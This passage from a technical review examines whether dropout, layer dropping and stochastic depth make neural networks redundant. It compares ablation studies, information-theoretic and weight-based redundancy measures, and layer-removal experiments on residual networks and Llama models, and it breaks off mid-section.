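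AL2 never removes a unit during training, yet by epoch 700 it had produced a more robust network than dropout had. So dropout can produce this kind of robustness, but it isn't necessary for it. Dropout also kept the activations small. By epoch 700, the activation measure that AL2 penalises was 1.9 with dropout and 119 with no regulariser. Quite possibly, dropout and AL2 both work by limiting memorisation, and copying has little to do with it. El Helou and colleagues trained only one network for each combination of settings, so we can't draw conclusions from small differences in the table, but the gap between dropout and no regulariser is bigger than that.

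### Damage that the average hides

All these curves use accuracy averaged over every class, which can hide large losses in individual classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed single units from classifiers and measured accuracy for each class separately. One of their networks, an AlexNet, sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place and had a unit that responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on bedrooms and by 23 on youth hostels.

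The two results are compatible because overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit also slightly improves accuracy on some classes, which further hides the loss. A flat ablation curve can therefore mean that other units compute the same signal, or that the removed units mattered for only a few classes.

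Zhou and colleagues summarised each unit by the largest accuracy loss that its removal caused in any class. For over half of the units in the last convolutional layer of the place classifier, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. With 365 classes, noise will usually make the largest loss positive even for a useless unit, so as a control they removed random combinations of units in the same way. The worst losses were smaller for these combinations than for single units.

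They then retrained the network with 50% dropout on the feature maps of that layer. The original already used dropout in two later layers, so the comparison isolates the effect of dropout in one place. Three things changed:

- The worst loss in any class became much smaller for units throughout the layer.
- The layer had far fewer interpretable units, meaning units whose activity matched a visual concept that people had labelled in the images.
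- Removing units from the layer before it became more damaging.

Overall accuracy was also 2% lower.

The decrease in interpretable units is some evidence against duplication. If dropout had made spare copies of the bed detector, the copies would also have responded to beds, and the layer should have kept its interpretable units. Zhou and colleagues describe dropout as scattering the information about each class across the units, which sounds more like distributed coding. But this evidence comes from only one architecture and one dropout rate, and it contrasts with Srivastava and colleagues' autoencoder, whose units looked more meaningful with dropout.

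The increased damage in the earlier layer suggests that making one layer more robust can make another less robust. An experimenter who removed units only from the layer with dropout would have missed this.

### Selective units that seem not to matter

A related dispute concerns class selectivity, which compares a unit's average activation on the class that activates it most with its average on all the others. It runs from 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes to 1 for a unit that is active for only one class. Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity barely predicted how much damage removing a unit did in the digit network. In the CIFAR-10 network, removing the more selective units did less damage. They suggested that selective units might even be harmful.

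Duplication could also produce this pattern. If a network had four copies of a unit that detects dogs, all four would be highly selective, and removing any one of them might do no harm.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed the result for overall accuracy but found that selectivity predicted the largest loss of accuracy in any single class well. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found another reason for the pattern. Later layers contain more selective and more informative units, but removing units from them does less damage. Pooling the layers therefore makes informative units look unimportant. Within a single layer, the more informative units usually mattered more, at least in networks of ReLU units. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data.

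The distortion was worst in networks trained with dropout. In these networks, most units in the early layer carried less information about the class than any unit in the later layer, so ranking all the units together meant removing almost the entire early layer first. Ablation curves for networks trained with and without dropout should therefore be compared layer by layer.

Amjad and colleagues also reported apparent redundancy without dropout. In networks trained with weight decay on images of clothing, they could remove the 50 least informative of the 100 units in the later layer with negligible effect. They attribute this to redundancy because the units in that layer were active and informative, so it is unlikely that half of them were idle.

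All of this evidence comes from removing units after training. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead changed selectivity during training, by adding a term to the loss that pushed it up or down. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) summarises their result as showing that selectivity was neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for good performance. It also reports that suppressing selectivity from the start of training made the network significantly worse, but suppressing it from the fifth epoch onward did not. A unit's importance during training can therefore differ from its importance in the finished network, and removing units after training measures only the latter.

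### Training for broken hardware

Some engineers train networks with random failures because chips and sensors break. Their studies are useful here because they often include a comparison with networks trained without dropout, which Morcos and colleagues left out.

In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) consider an output of 1 that is the average of $n$ interchangeable units, each of which fails with probability $p$. The output falls by $p$ on average, however large $n$ is. Sharing the signal among more units only makes the loss more predictable, which is the benefit the dropout penalty rewards. To remove the average loss as well, they propose taking the median of several copies, which stays accurate as long as most of the copies work.

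Senysh and Bychkov (2025), in *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation*, trained a tiny network to predict a number from ten synthetic inputs, with and without 50% dropout. The network had two hidden layers of ten units. They designed it to run each unit on its own cheap microcontroller, so that unplugging a microcontroller removes its unit.

| Hidden units disabled | Error with dropout | Error without dropout |
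|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0.0142 | 0.0128 |
| 3 of 20 | 0.0168 (+18%) | 0.0312 (+144%) |
| 5 of 20 | 0.0211 (+49%) | 0.0687 (+437%) |

The network trained with dropout performed slightly worse than the other when intact, but much better after units were removed. This is weak evidence because the task is artificial and the network very small, but the direction of the effect is clear.

The result also differs from the pattern in Morcos and colleagues' paper. This network trained with half its units missing, yet its error had nearly tripled by the time 7 of the 20 were gone. The measure of performance probably explains part of the difference. Dropout's rescaling stops when training ends, so the sum shrinks when a unit fails later. A smaller sum doesn't change a classifier's answer as long as the right class still has the highest score, but it does add error when a network has to output an exact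 number.

*Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) reports a larger effect in a network that detects events from eight sensors. One version was trained with sensors randomly switched off (sensor dropout) and the other with all of them on. The score, AUC, is the probability that the network ranks a real event above a non-event, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both versions scored 1.000 with every sensor working. With four sensors lost, the version trained without dropout fell to 0.741, while the one trained with it fell only to 0.982. With seven lost, both did poorly, scoring 0.543 and 0.586 respectively.

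Sensor dropout removes inputs instead of internal units. The network didn't have to create the redundancy, because the sensors already carried overlapping information. Without sensor dropout, it relied more heavily on individual sensors. Its designers had also built in redundant internal modules, and losing one of these left the AUC at 0.997 or higher even without sensor dropout. Random failures in training helped the network learn to use the overlap between sensors, but made little difference to how well it tolerated losing a module.

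Training with simulated failures can also teach a network to route information around a missing part instead of duplicating that part's computation. *ResiliNet* (2020) describes a network spread over several physical machines, with extra connections that skip past each one. Its training method, failout, shuts down whole machines at random, so information has to take the skip connections. The method doesn't require this alternative route to repeat the missing machine's computation.

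Dropping the most important units more often should make a network even more robust to losing units. Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Excitation Dropout* by estimating each unit's share of the evidence for the right class and dropping units with larger shares more often. In a layer of 2,048 units with a base dropout rate of 50%, their formula drops a unit with an average share half the time, and a unit that supplies 1% of the evidence, about twenty times the average, about 95% of the time.

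They compared targeted dropout, which drops important units, with no dropout, ordinary dropout and a version whose rate rises during training, averaging results over five networks for each. On all four of their image and video datasets, the probability given to the right class fell most slowly in the networks trained with targeted dropout, whether units were removed at random or in order of relevance, starting with the most relevant. These networks also spread the evidence over more units. On CIFAR-100, an average of 943 units were active, compared with 453 under ordinary dropout, and the largest share of the evidence held by any one unit was 0.5% rather than 1.1%. This is good evidence that dropping important units spreads a signal out, but it doesn't show whether the additional units repeat the signal or each carry a different part of it.

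### Why a removal curve cannot identify copies

These experiments make it likely that dropout increases a network's tolerance to losing units, at least in the layer where training applied it and at removal rates close to the training rate. The memorising networks of Morcos and colleagues are the clearest evidence that the dropout rate itself matters. The minimum-copies argument is one explanation of their curves, but a network could also learn just enough of a safety margin.

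Suppose a classifier adds up 100 units, each contributing 1, and gives the right answer as long as the total stays above 80. It is still right after losing 10 units, which leaves a total of 90, but not after losing 30, which leaves 70. Its accuracy curve is flat at first and then falls steeply, much like the curves for shuffled labels. Training with a higher dropout rate would reward a wider margin between the total and the threshold, so accuracy would fall only after more units were removed.

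Removing units at random gives the same accuracy curve whether the 100 units are identical (duplication) or each responds to a different detail of the image (distributed coding). More precise measurements of accuracy therefore would not distinguish the two.

Removing pairs of units also can't show whether they are redundant if the experimenter measures only accuracy. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) found that removing two units from a small digit classifier did more damage than the two separate removals added together, and took this as a sign of redundancy. They may be right, but unrelated units can produce the same result. Suppose the right digit leads its nearest rival by 1.5, and two unrelated units each add 1 to that lead. Removing either one leaves a lead of 0.5 and a correct answer, while removing both makes the answer wrong. The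 units look redundant because accuracy depends only on which digit is ahead, not by how much. Measuring the lead itself would show that removing each unit reduces the lead by 1, whether or not the other unit is present.

Ablation can also miss redundancy. *Frivolous Units* (2019) distinguishes prunable units, whose removal doesn't change the output much, from redundant units, whose activity is a linear combination of other units' activity in the same layer. A redundant unit need not be prunable. When the next step adds up exact copies, removing one still lowers the output, so that unit would look important in an ablation. Finding such copies requires comparing the units' activations.

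## Measuring whether dropout duplicates features

Researchers can also look for copies directly by comparing a trained network's units with each other. Studies that have done this disagree, partly because they counted different things as redundancy. Dropout raised redundancy in tiny networks trained on logic gates and in one type of image classifier, but hardly changed it in two others. In a separate set of eight classifiers with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8, the rate had almost no effect on redundancy.

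### Information that two units share

Partial information decomposition divides the information that two units carry about a target into parts. Suppose the target $Y$ is a fair coin flip, which contains one bit of information, and $C$ is a second, independent coin flip.

| Kind of information | Unit 1 holds | Unit 2 holds | Unit 1 alone | Unit 2 alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | $Y$ | $Y$ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
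| Unique | $Y$ | $C$ | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Synergistic | $C$ | whether $C$ and $Y$ differ | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In the synergistic case, neither unit alone helps anyone guess $Y$, but the two together determine it. Real units usually carry a mixture. If $R$, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $S$ are the redundant, unique and synergistic amounts, then

$$I_1 = R + U_1, \qquad I_2 = R + U_2, \qquad I_{12} = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

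where $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the information that each unit carries alone and $I_{12}$ is the information they carry jointly.

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, measured redundancy in networks with two hidden layers of ten units each. Some networks learned a COPY gate, which outputs the first of two input bits and ignores the second, and others learned XOR, which outputs 1 if the two bits differ. They trained the networks with dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. For every pair of units in a layer, they estimated how much redundant information the pair carried about the next layer's state, then averaged over the pairs.

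Redundancy in the hidden layers rose significantly with dropout on both tasks. The comparison includes networks trained without dropout, so it supports the view that dropout is enough to produce redundancy, at least in networks this small. Dropout also made the COPY networks discard information about the second input bit, which the task doesn't require, while the XOR networks kept information about both bits.

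The result on COPY is therefore a little less striking than it looks. Once a network has discarded the irrelevant bit, only one bit remains, and any two units that carry all of it are redundant by definition. Some of the increase in redundancy could come from discarding the irrelevant bit rather than from adding copies of the relevant one. XOR doesn't have this problem, because the network needs both inputs.

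The three equations have four unknowns, so they don't determine how much information is redundant. Suppose the next layer holds two independent bits, and unit 1 carries only the first while unit 2 carries only the second. The units share no information, but the equations hold for any $R$ between 0 and 1, as long as $S = R$. One common definition sets $R$ to the smaller of $I_1$ and $I_2$, which would give a full bit of redundancy here. A rise in $R$ is therefore evidence of more overlap between units, but it doesn't measure how many copies of a signal they carry.

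### Units that match

A different approach is to check whether each unit has a close match elsewhere in its layer. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, did this for image classifiers. For each unit they collected the images that activated it most, cropped to the relevant part. They fed these to a second model, such as CLIP, which turns images into lists of numbers so that images with similar content get similar lists. The average over a unit's images is a vector $\vartheta_k$ that summarises what unit $k$ responds to. The redundancy of $m$ units is then

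$$I_{\text{red}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max_{j\neq k}\,\cos(\vartheta_k, \vartheta_j)$$

where the cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way. Each unit gets a score for its similarity to its closest match, and the measure is the average score.

Dreyer and colleagues trained VGG-13, an older convolutional network, on part of ImageNet, with eight runs for each setting. Dropout made the units more redundant. It also made the images that most activated each unit more alike, so it was easier to see what the unit responded to. This matches the result from Srivastava and colleagues' autoencoder, but Zhou and colleagues' place classifier lost interpretable units with dropout. Dropout had little effect on ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, which are residual networks.

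The measure uses only each unit's closest match, so a layer with two copies of every unit scores 1, the same as a layer with ten. It can also treat units that do different jobs as close matches. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of zebra stripes and boarfish stripes, which are similar in meaning but could be very different features for a network that has to tell the two animals apart. This matters for the VGG-13 result because dropout also made units more specific to particular classes. A unit for dogs' ears and a unit for dogs' tails might well count as a close match without being copies.

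Comparing weights avoids that problem. Two units in the same layer with the same incoming weights have the same activation on every input, so they are exact copies. Trained weights are almost never exactly equal, but the weights in a layer tend to cluster around a few values, so *RED* (Yvinec, Cord and colleagues, 2021) first rounded each weight to the peak of its cluster. It then merged all units that had become identical and added up their outgoing weights. This leaves the output of the rounded network unchanged, because the next layer adds its inputs and still receives the same total.

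Researchers who wanted to make networks smaller thought dropout might get in the way by reducing redundancy. They retrained ResNet-56, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 with various dropout rates on the last layer, ten times per rate. To their surprise, dropout considerably increased the share of parameters they could remove by merging identical units, although the share varied a lot between runs. The increase was smaller when they also merged units that were only similar, and it vanished after a final step that breaks convolutional filters into simpler pieces.

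The disappearance is weak evidence against duplication. Merging identical units removed 58% of the standard ResNet-56's parameters, and the whole procedure removed 85%. The later steps can remove the same surplus by other means, which leaves little room for dropout to show an effect. The rounding is a more serious concern. If dropout makes the weights cluster around fewer values, the rounding becomes coarser, and more units will look identical even though they weren't close to identical before.

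### Random subsets of a layer

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, found almost no effect of dropout. (This is a different Nanda from the co-author of the self-repair study.) They took image classifiers trained on ImageNet and looked mainly at the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. They picked some of its units at random and trained a new linear classifier to solve a different task from those units alone, such as sorting the small photographs of CIFAR-10. If a small random subset does nearly as well as the full layer, the layer has what they call diffused redundancy:

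$$\text{DR} = 1 - \frac{f}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of units in the layer, and $f$ is the smallest number of randomly chosen units that, on average, reaches a chosen share of the full layer's accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 has 2,048 units in this layer. With a target of 90% of the full accuracy, its DR was 0.9 on CIFAR-10, so about 205 random units were enough. On a dataset with 102 kinds of flower, its DR was only 0.2, so the new classifier needed about 1,640.

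They then trained eight ResNet-50 networks with dropout on the penultimate layer, at rates from 0.1 to 0.8. They expected DR to rise, since dropout should force the network to spread similar information across the layer, but it was almost the same at every rate. Other changes did affect DR. It was clearly higher in networks trained on images altered to fool them (adversarial training), and it fell when the researchers made the layer narrower.

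However, a layer can have a high DR without containing any copies. Suppose a layer of 100 units carries ten independent signals. In one version, each signal has ten identical units. In another, every unit holds a different random blend of all ten signals. With ten randomly chosen units from the blended layer, a linear classifier can recover all ten signals exactly, because it has ten equations in ten unknowns. With ten from the copied layer, it misses about three of the ten signals on average. The blended layer gets the higher DR even though it has no duplicate units. If dropout turned blends into copies, DR could stay flat or fall.

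Another result from the same study suggests this is a real possibility. Nanda and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with DeCov, a penalty on correlations between the activations of different units. Exact copies are perfectly correlated, so DeCov penalizes them directly, but DR hardly changed. Either the penalty was too weak to remove many copies, there were few copies to begin with, or DR doesn't depend much on copies.

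The measured redundancy also depends on the task. The network learned to separate a thousand classes, but a new classifier for CIFAR-10 only has to separate ten. The test therefore can't detect copies of a signal that only helps with, for example, dog breeds. DR also relies on average accuracy, which hides losses in single classes. Nanda and colleagues found that the accuracy lost by discarding units came mostly from a few classes.

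The null result is still good evidence that dropout did not make the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 more spread out than it already was. Many people would have predicted that dropout would increase the spread.

### The cost in features

If each signal takes up more units, a layer of fixed width has room for fewer signals. Bereska and colleagues measured this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Researchers treat each direction as a feature. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation, the effective number of features is

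$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one has a 70% share and the other three have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6, because the weaker features count for less.

They trained simple networks on three tasks at once. Each task was to determine whether the number of "on" bits among four particular input bits was odd or even. They used hidden layers of 16, 32, 64 and 128 units and dropout rates from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. As the dropout rate rose, the effective number of features fell steadily, by up to 50%. The fall was sharp in narrow networks and much milder in wide ones.

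Bereska and colleagues suggest that dropout forces each feature to occupy several units, which crowds out less essential features. They build on Marshall and Kirchner's *Understanding Polysemanticity in Neural Networks through Coding Theory* (2024), which they cite as showing that dropout spreads features over several units so that they survive random deactivation. As a result, individual units become polysemantic, meaning that each takes part in several features. Units can become polysemantic even as the number of features falls. For example, four units could hold four features, one each, or two features that are each spread over all four units. Only the second arrangement has polysemantic units, although it holds fewer features.

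The crowding-out explanation is plausible, and the linear theory predicts something similar, in which a copy of a strong signal replaces a weak one. But Bereska and colleagues offer the explanation as an interpretation, supported indirectly by the finding that narrow networks lose more features. They counted features but not how many units each feature occupied. $F$ can't measure this, because a signal is a single direction in the activations whether it is held by one unit or by four identical units.

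A simpler explanation is that the networks didn't learn the tasks as well. Accuracy fell along with the feature count. With 16 hidden units and a dropout rate of 0.9, only 1.6 units are active on average at each training step, so such a network probably couldn't learn three parity tasks. We shouldn't expect a network to have features for a task it never learned. Dropout would also impair learning most in narrow networks, so the effect of width doesn't distinguish the two explanations. Counting the units per feature in networks with equal accuracy would distinguish them.

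*Superposition and Dropout*, a forum post written for a hackathon, tests dropout in a toy model from Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an autoencoder that encodes many features in a few hidden units. Superposition means storing more features than there are units, which works when features are rarely present and so seldom interfere with each other. Adding dropout to the hidden units generally reduced superposition. The models with dropout also performed worse, even with more training. But a model without dropout, trained only until it performed equally badly, still had much more superposition, so poor performance doesn't account for the whole effect in this toy model.

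The smallest version, with five sparse features and two hidden units, is the most informative. Without dropout, the model stored all five features as directions spaced evenly like the points of a pentagon, and most of those directions used both units. With dropout, the model never stored more than four features, arranged as opposite pairs along the two units, so each feature used only one unit, which is the opposite of redundant encoding.

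The post's explanation is that a feature spread over $k$ units keeps all of them under dropout with probability $(1-p)^k$. At a dropout rate of 0.15, that probability is 85% for one unit and 44% for five. Spreading a feature still helps if the next step can work with any surviving copy, but it hurts if features are packed so tightly that losing one unit makes one feature look like another.

The toy model showed an exception when the features were dense (present in most examples) and differed in importance. Dropout then seemed to encourage a weak representation of the less important features, and so slightly more superposition. The author suspects that some initial redundancy is responsible but calls the explanations mostly speculative.

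### Why the results differ

A lot of the disagreement comes down to what each measure can detect.

| Measure | Do exact copies raise it? | Does distributed coding raise it? | Change with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant information (Proca and colleagues) | Yes | Sometimes | Rose |
| Closest match by top images (Dreyer and colleagues) | Yes | Not usually | Rose in VGG-13, barely moved in ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 |
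| Identical weights after rounding (Yvinec and colleagues) | Yes | No | Rose, with large variation |
| Random subsets (Nanda and colleagues) | Yes, but blends can raise it more | Yes | Almost none |
| Effective features (Bereska and colleagues) | No | No | Fell |

The three measures that respond mainly to overlap between individual units all rose in at least one network, but the random-subset measure, which increases with any kind of spreading, did not. So it is quite possible that dropout makes some units more alike without making the layer as a whole more spread out. Differences in how the measures define redundancy can't be the only reason the results vary, though, because ResNet-50 hardly responded to dropout on two different measures.

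The task and the width of the network matter because copies need spare units. Ten units are far more than a logic gate requires, so the networks of Proca and colleagues could add copies without displacing other features. The toy autoencoder had more features than units, so any copy would have displaced a feature. ResNet-50 may have so many units that its signals are already well spread before dropout is added. If so, dropout would add little redundancy, because each extra copy lowers the dropout penalty by less than the one before.

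Width doesn't explain everything either, since a standard VGG-13 did respond to dropout even though its last hidden layer has 4,096 units, twice as many as ResNet-50's. The type of layer might be the reason. The last hidden layers of VGG-13 are fully connected, so each unit has its own incoming weights and can easily become a copy of another. The last hidden layer of a residual network averages a sum that several blocks have added to, so two of its units match only if those contributions add up to the same total in both. This is a guess, and the ResNet-56 of Yvinec and colleagues is evidence against it, because that residual network did gain identical units.

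These measurements all compare units within a single layer. A commenter on *Superposition and Dropout* suggested that dropout might reduce overlap inside each component of a transformer while creating redundancy between components, so that if a computation fails in one component, another still performs it. The author had not tested this, and none of the measures in the table would detect it.

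## Removing whole layers, with and without layer dropping in training

A network could also duplicate work between layers, which comparing units within a layer would miss. The most direct test is to remove a whole layer and measure how much worse the network performs. Dropping layers during training should help a network tolerate this, just as dropout helps it tolerate missing units. Many networks trained with every layer present can also lose one with little harm, so the effect of layer dropping has to be measured against networks trained without it.

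### Stochastic depth step by step

Huang and colleagues, who skipped random blocks of layers during training, gave block $\ell$ of a network with $L$ blocks the survival probability

$$p_\ell = 1 - \frac{\ell}{L}(1 - p_L)$$

where $p_L$ is the survival probability of the last block. Early blocks survive more often because they extract basic features that later blocks use.

With four blocks and $p_L = 0.5$, the survival probabilities are 0.875, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5. Suppose the draw for one batch keeps blocks 1, 2 and 4 and skips block 3. Block 4 then receives the running total from block 2, and training adjusts the weights of blocks 1, 2 and 4 only. The next batch gets a new draw. On average, 2.75 blocks run per batch, and all four run in about one batch out of five.

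Stochastic depth keeps all the blocks of the 54-block network in only about one training step in 22 million. Training on CIFAR-10 took roughly 176,000 steps, so very likely no step trained the complete network. The complete network still had a test error of 5.25%, compared with 6.41% for the same architecture trained with every block present. On ImageNet, stochastic depth did not reduce the error, which was 21.98% with it and 21.78% without it.

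Huang and colleagues didn't test whether their networks also tolerated the removal of blocks after training.

### Cutting shallow transformers out of deep ones

Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, applied the idea to transformers and called it LayerDrop. They skipped each layer with probability 0.2 during training, then deleted some layers, usually every other one, to get a smaller and faster model. They wanted to "induce group redundancy", but they measured performance after deletion, not redundancy itself.

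One of their tests used a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles. They scored it by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The complete model scored 18.3 on the test set (lower is better), slightly better than the 18.7 of an earlier model with the same architecture and no LayerDrop. After Fan and colleagues deleted eight layers, the model scored 20.78 on the validation set. The two sets contain different texts, so the difference between 18.3 and 20.78 is only a rough guide to the damage. More training improved the eight-layer model's score only to 20.56, so the remaining layers already worked well together.

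Transformers trained without LayerDrop performed poorly when layers were removed in the same way. The pruned LayerDrop models even did better than small models that Fan and colleagues trained from scratch at the same depth, in language modelling, translation and summarisation.

They also pruned RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words. With six layers left, it scored 82.9% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while a six-layer model trained from scratch scored 82.3%. This is weaker evidence that the model tolerates missing layers, because they trained the pruned model on each task after removing the layers.

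Fan and colleagues suggest a simple rule for choosing the drop rate. To end up with $r$ layers out of $N$, training should skip layers at the rate

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{r}{N}$$

so that the average network in training has the target depth. Keeping 8 layers out of 16 calls for a rate of 0.5. At the rate of 0.2 that they actually used, eight or more layers are missing in fewer than one step in a hundred, yet the model still worked with eight missing. This is unlike the memorising networks of Morcos and colleagues, whose accuracy fell steeply soon after the share of missing units passed the dropout rate. Higher rates did help when Fan and colleagues wanted to remove many layers.

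The choice of layers to remove also mattered. Deleting a run of consecutive layers was harmful, and deleting the whole first or last half was especially bad. In random deletions of eight layers, losing the first or last layer did the most damage. If LayerDrop had spread copies of everything through the network, the choice of layers would have mattered much less.

### Networks that never lost a layer in training

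Much of this tolerance doesn't require layer dropping. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and deleted one layer or block at a time. One was a 15-layer version of VGG, which has no skip connections, so each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. Deleting any layer reduced its accuracy to chance. The other was a residual network with 54 blocks, and deleting any one of them made no noticeable difference, except for the downsampling blocks, which reduce the size of the image grid. Deleting one of those did modest damage.

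Deleting a layer changes the next layer's input much more in VGG than in a residual network. Suppose the running total in a residual network is 10 and the next block adds 0.5. Without that block, the following block receives 10 instead of 10.5. In VGG, the following layer receives the deleted layer's input instead of its output, and the two may have little in common. So the comparison shows that skip connections limit the damage from a deletion, but not that residual blocks duplicate each other.

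Veit and colleagues explain their result by counting paths. With two blocks, the output is

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

so information can pass through both blocks, either one, or neither, which makes four paths. A network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths, and deleting a block removes half of them. Deleting 10 of the 54 blocks leaves only one path in 1,024, but short paths survive much more often than long ones. About 34% of the paths through five blocks remain, compared with 0.035% of the paths through 27 blocks.

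Removing 10 blocks raised the network's error from about 6% to around 20%, and removing 20 severely hurt its performance. Because the error rose smoothly as more blocks were removed, Veit and colleagues compare the network to an ensemble, a group of models whose combined predictions get gradually worse as members are removed.

But the number of paths doesn't measure how much each path contributes. A network in which 53 of the 54 blocks add nothing also has $2^{54}$ paths. It would survive the loss of any of those 53 blocks, even though they aren't redundant copies.

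Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, repeated the single-layer test on Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer raised perplexity almost imperceptibly. They judged this from a chart that also shows the first layer's effect, which is so large that moderate effects from other layers could look small. Still, this is good evidence that a transformer can tolerate the loss of almost any one layer even when it was trained without layer dropping.

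### Removing the second half of a language model

Ordinary language models do much worse when they lose many consecutive layers. Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LayerSkip* with early exit, which stops after a chosen layer and computes logits directly from the residual stream. Exiting after layer 16 of 32 is the same as deleting the last 16 layers.

They also trained versions of Meta's Llama models to tolerate early exit. Their method drops layers during training, at rates that rise from zero in the first layer to a maximum in the last. It also adds an early-exit loss, which trains the model to predict the next token from intermediate layers as well as from the last one. They started from finished models and trained them further, for 52 billion tokens in the case of Llama 2.

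| Model and test | All layers, original | All layers, LayerSkip | First half only, original | First half only, LayerSkip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, perplexity on Wikipedia | 4.32 | 4.30 | 1,900 | 8.12 |
| Llama 2 13B, perplexity on Wikipedia | 3.97 | 3.98 | 507 | 10.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU (multiple choice) | 55.2% | 53.7% | 49.2% | 52.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, NaturalQuestions (written answers) | 31.5% | 31.8% | 0.6% | 4.4% |
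| Llama 3 8B, perplexity on Wikipedia | 5.63 | 5.38 | 110,000 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU (multiple choice) | 66.5% | 60.5% | 27.6% | 38.1% |

The improvement is very large, but layer dropping may have caused little of it. With a maximum drop rate of 0.1, training skipped only about 1.4 of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B on average, so removing 16 at once went far beyond what training had prepared it for. The early-exit loss is a more likely cause, because it directly trains the output step to predict from intermediate layers. The original models also didn't get the additional training, so the comparison isn't matched.

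A perplexity of 1,900 also overstates how much of the prediction the later layers still had to compute. An ordinary model's output step is trained only on the last layer's output, and earlier layers may represent the same information in a different form. Belrose and colleagues fitted a simple linear translation from each layer to the last one, in Pythia and several other families of models. With this translation, the same output step made much better predictions from the intermediate layers, so some of the damage from early exit comes from the difference in form.

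The measured effect of removing layers also depends heavily on the test. Without the second half of its layers, the original Llama 2 13B kept most of its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, but almost none of its score on NaturalQuestions, where it has to write the answer. Elhoushi and colleagues point out that a multiple-choice answer needs one token picked from a few options, while a written answer needs a series of tokens, each picked from thousands, and one early mistake can spoil the rest. If a model gets each token right 90% of the time, it gets all of a ten-token answer right only about 35% of the time. Guessing also scores 25% on MMLU, which limits how far the score can fall. A researcher who tested only multiple choice could easily conclude that the second half of the model was mostly unnecessary.

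Early exit degraded the original Llama 3 8B much more than the Llama 2 models, reducing its MMLU score almost to the level of guessing. Elhoushi and colleagues suspect that longer training is responsible, because Llama 3 was trained on several times as much text. If they are right, results on lightly trained models will overstate how many layers can be removed from more thoroughly trained ones.

### Matched networks with and without layer dropping

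Isolating the effect of layer dropping requires comparing networks that differ only in whether they were trained with it. Veit and colleagues did this by deleting one block at a time from a residual network trained with stochastic depth and from an ordinary one. The network trained with stochastic depth performed only slightly better after deletions, mostly when the deleted block was a downsampling block. But deleting a single block hardly damaged the ordinary network, so this test couldn't have shown much benefit.

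Korol, Beck and Castrillon (2025), in *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference*, trained 54-block residual networks on CIFAR-10 with and without stochastic depth, then removed many blocks at once. For each number of blocks removed, they tried many combinations. Average accuracy fell much less in the network trained with stochastic depth.

The choice of blocks mattered here too. With 37 blocks missing, the best and worst combinations differed by almost 50 percentage points of accuracy. Korol and colleagues therefore deleted each block separately, ranked them by the damage, and removed the least important ones first. In the network trained with stochastic depth, removing 20 blocks this way lowered accuracy by only 0.23%, and removing 36 left an accuracy of 81.51%. They didn't remove the first block of any of the network's three segments. They used the test images for both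 the ranking and the final scores, which probably inflates the results a little.

Veit and colleagues saw a severe drop after deleting 20 blocks, but they picked the blocks at random, so their result is not directly comparable with these figures. Some of the difference comes from choosing blocks well. The averages over many combinations are better evidence of the effect of stochastic depth itself.

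The largest comparison for language models is *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026), from the chip company Cerebras and the university MBZUAI. The researchers ran more than 2,400 training experiments and tuned the training settings for each drop rate, so that a poorly tuned baseline wouldn't decide the result. When they skipped layers, the loss rose sharply right away in models trained without layer dropping, but gradually in models trained with it.

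The sharp rise is hard to reconcile with the results for Pythia 6.9B, where deleting a single layer did almost no harm. The models and the number of layers removed both differ, and either could explain the discrepancy. It's also quite possible that Pythia's losses would look larger on a finer scale.

Layer dropping also has a cost, which depends on how it is done. For a model with 906 million parameters, *Don't Drop Dropout* reports these changes in validation loss, relative to the same model trained with every layer:

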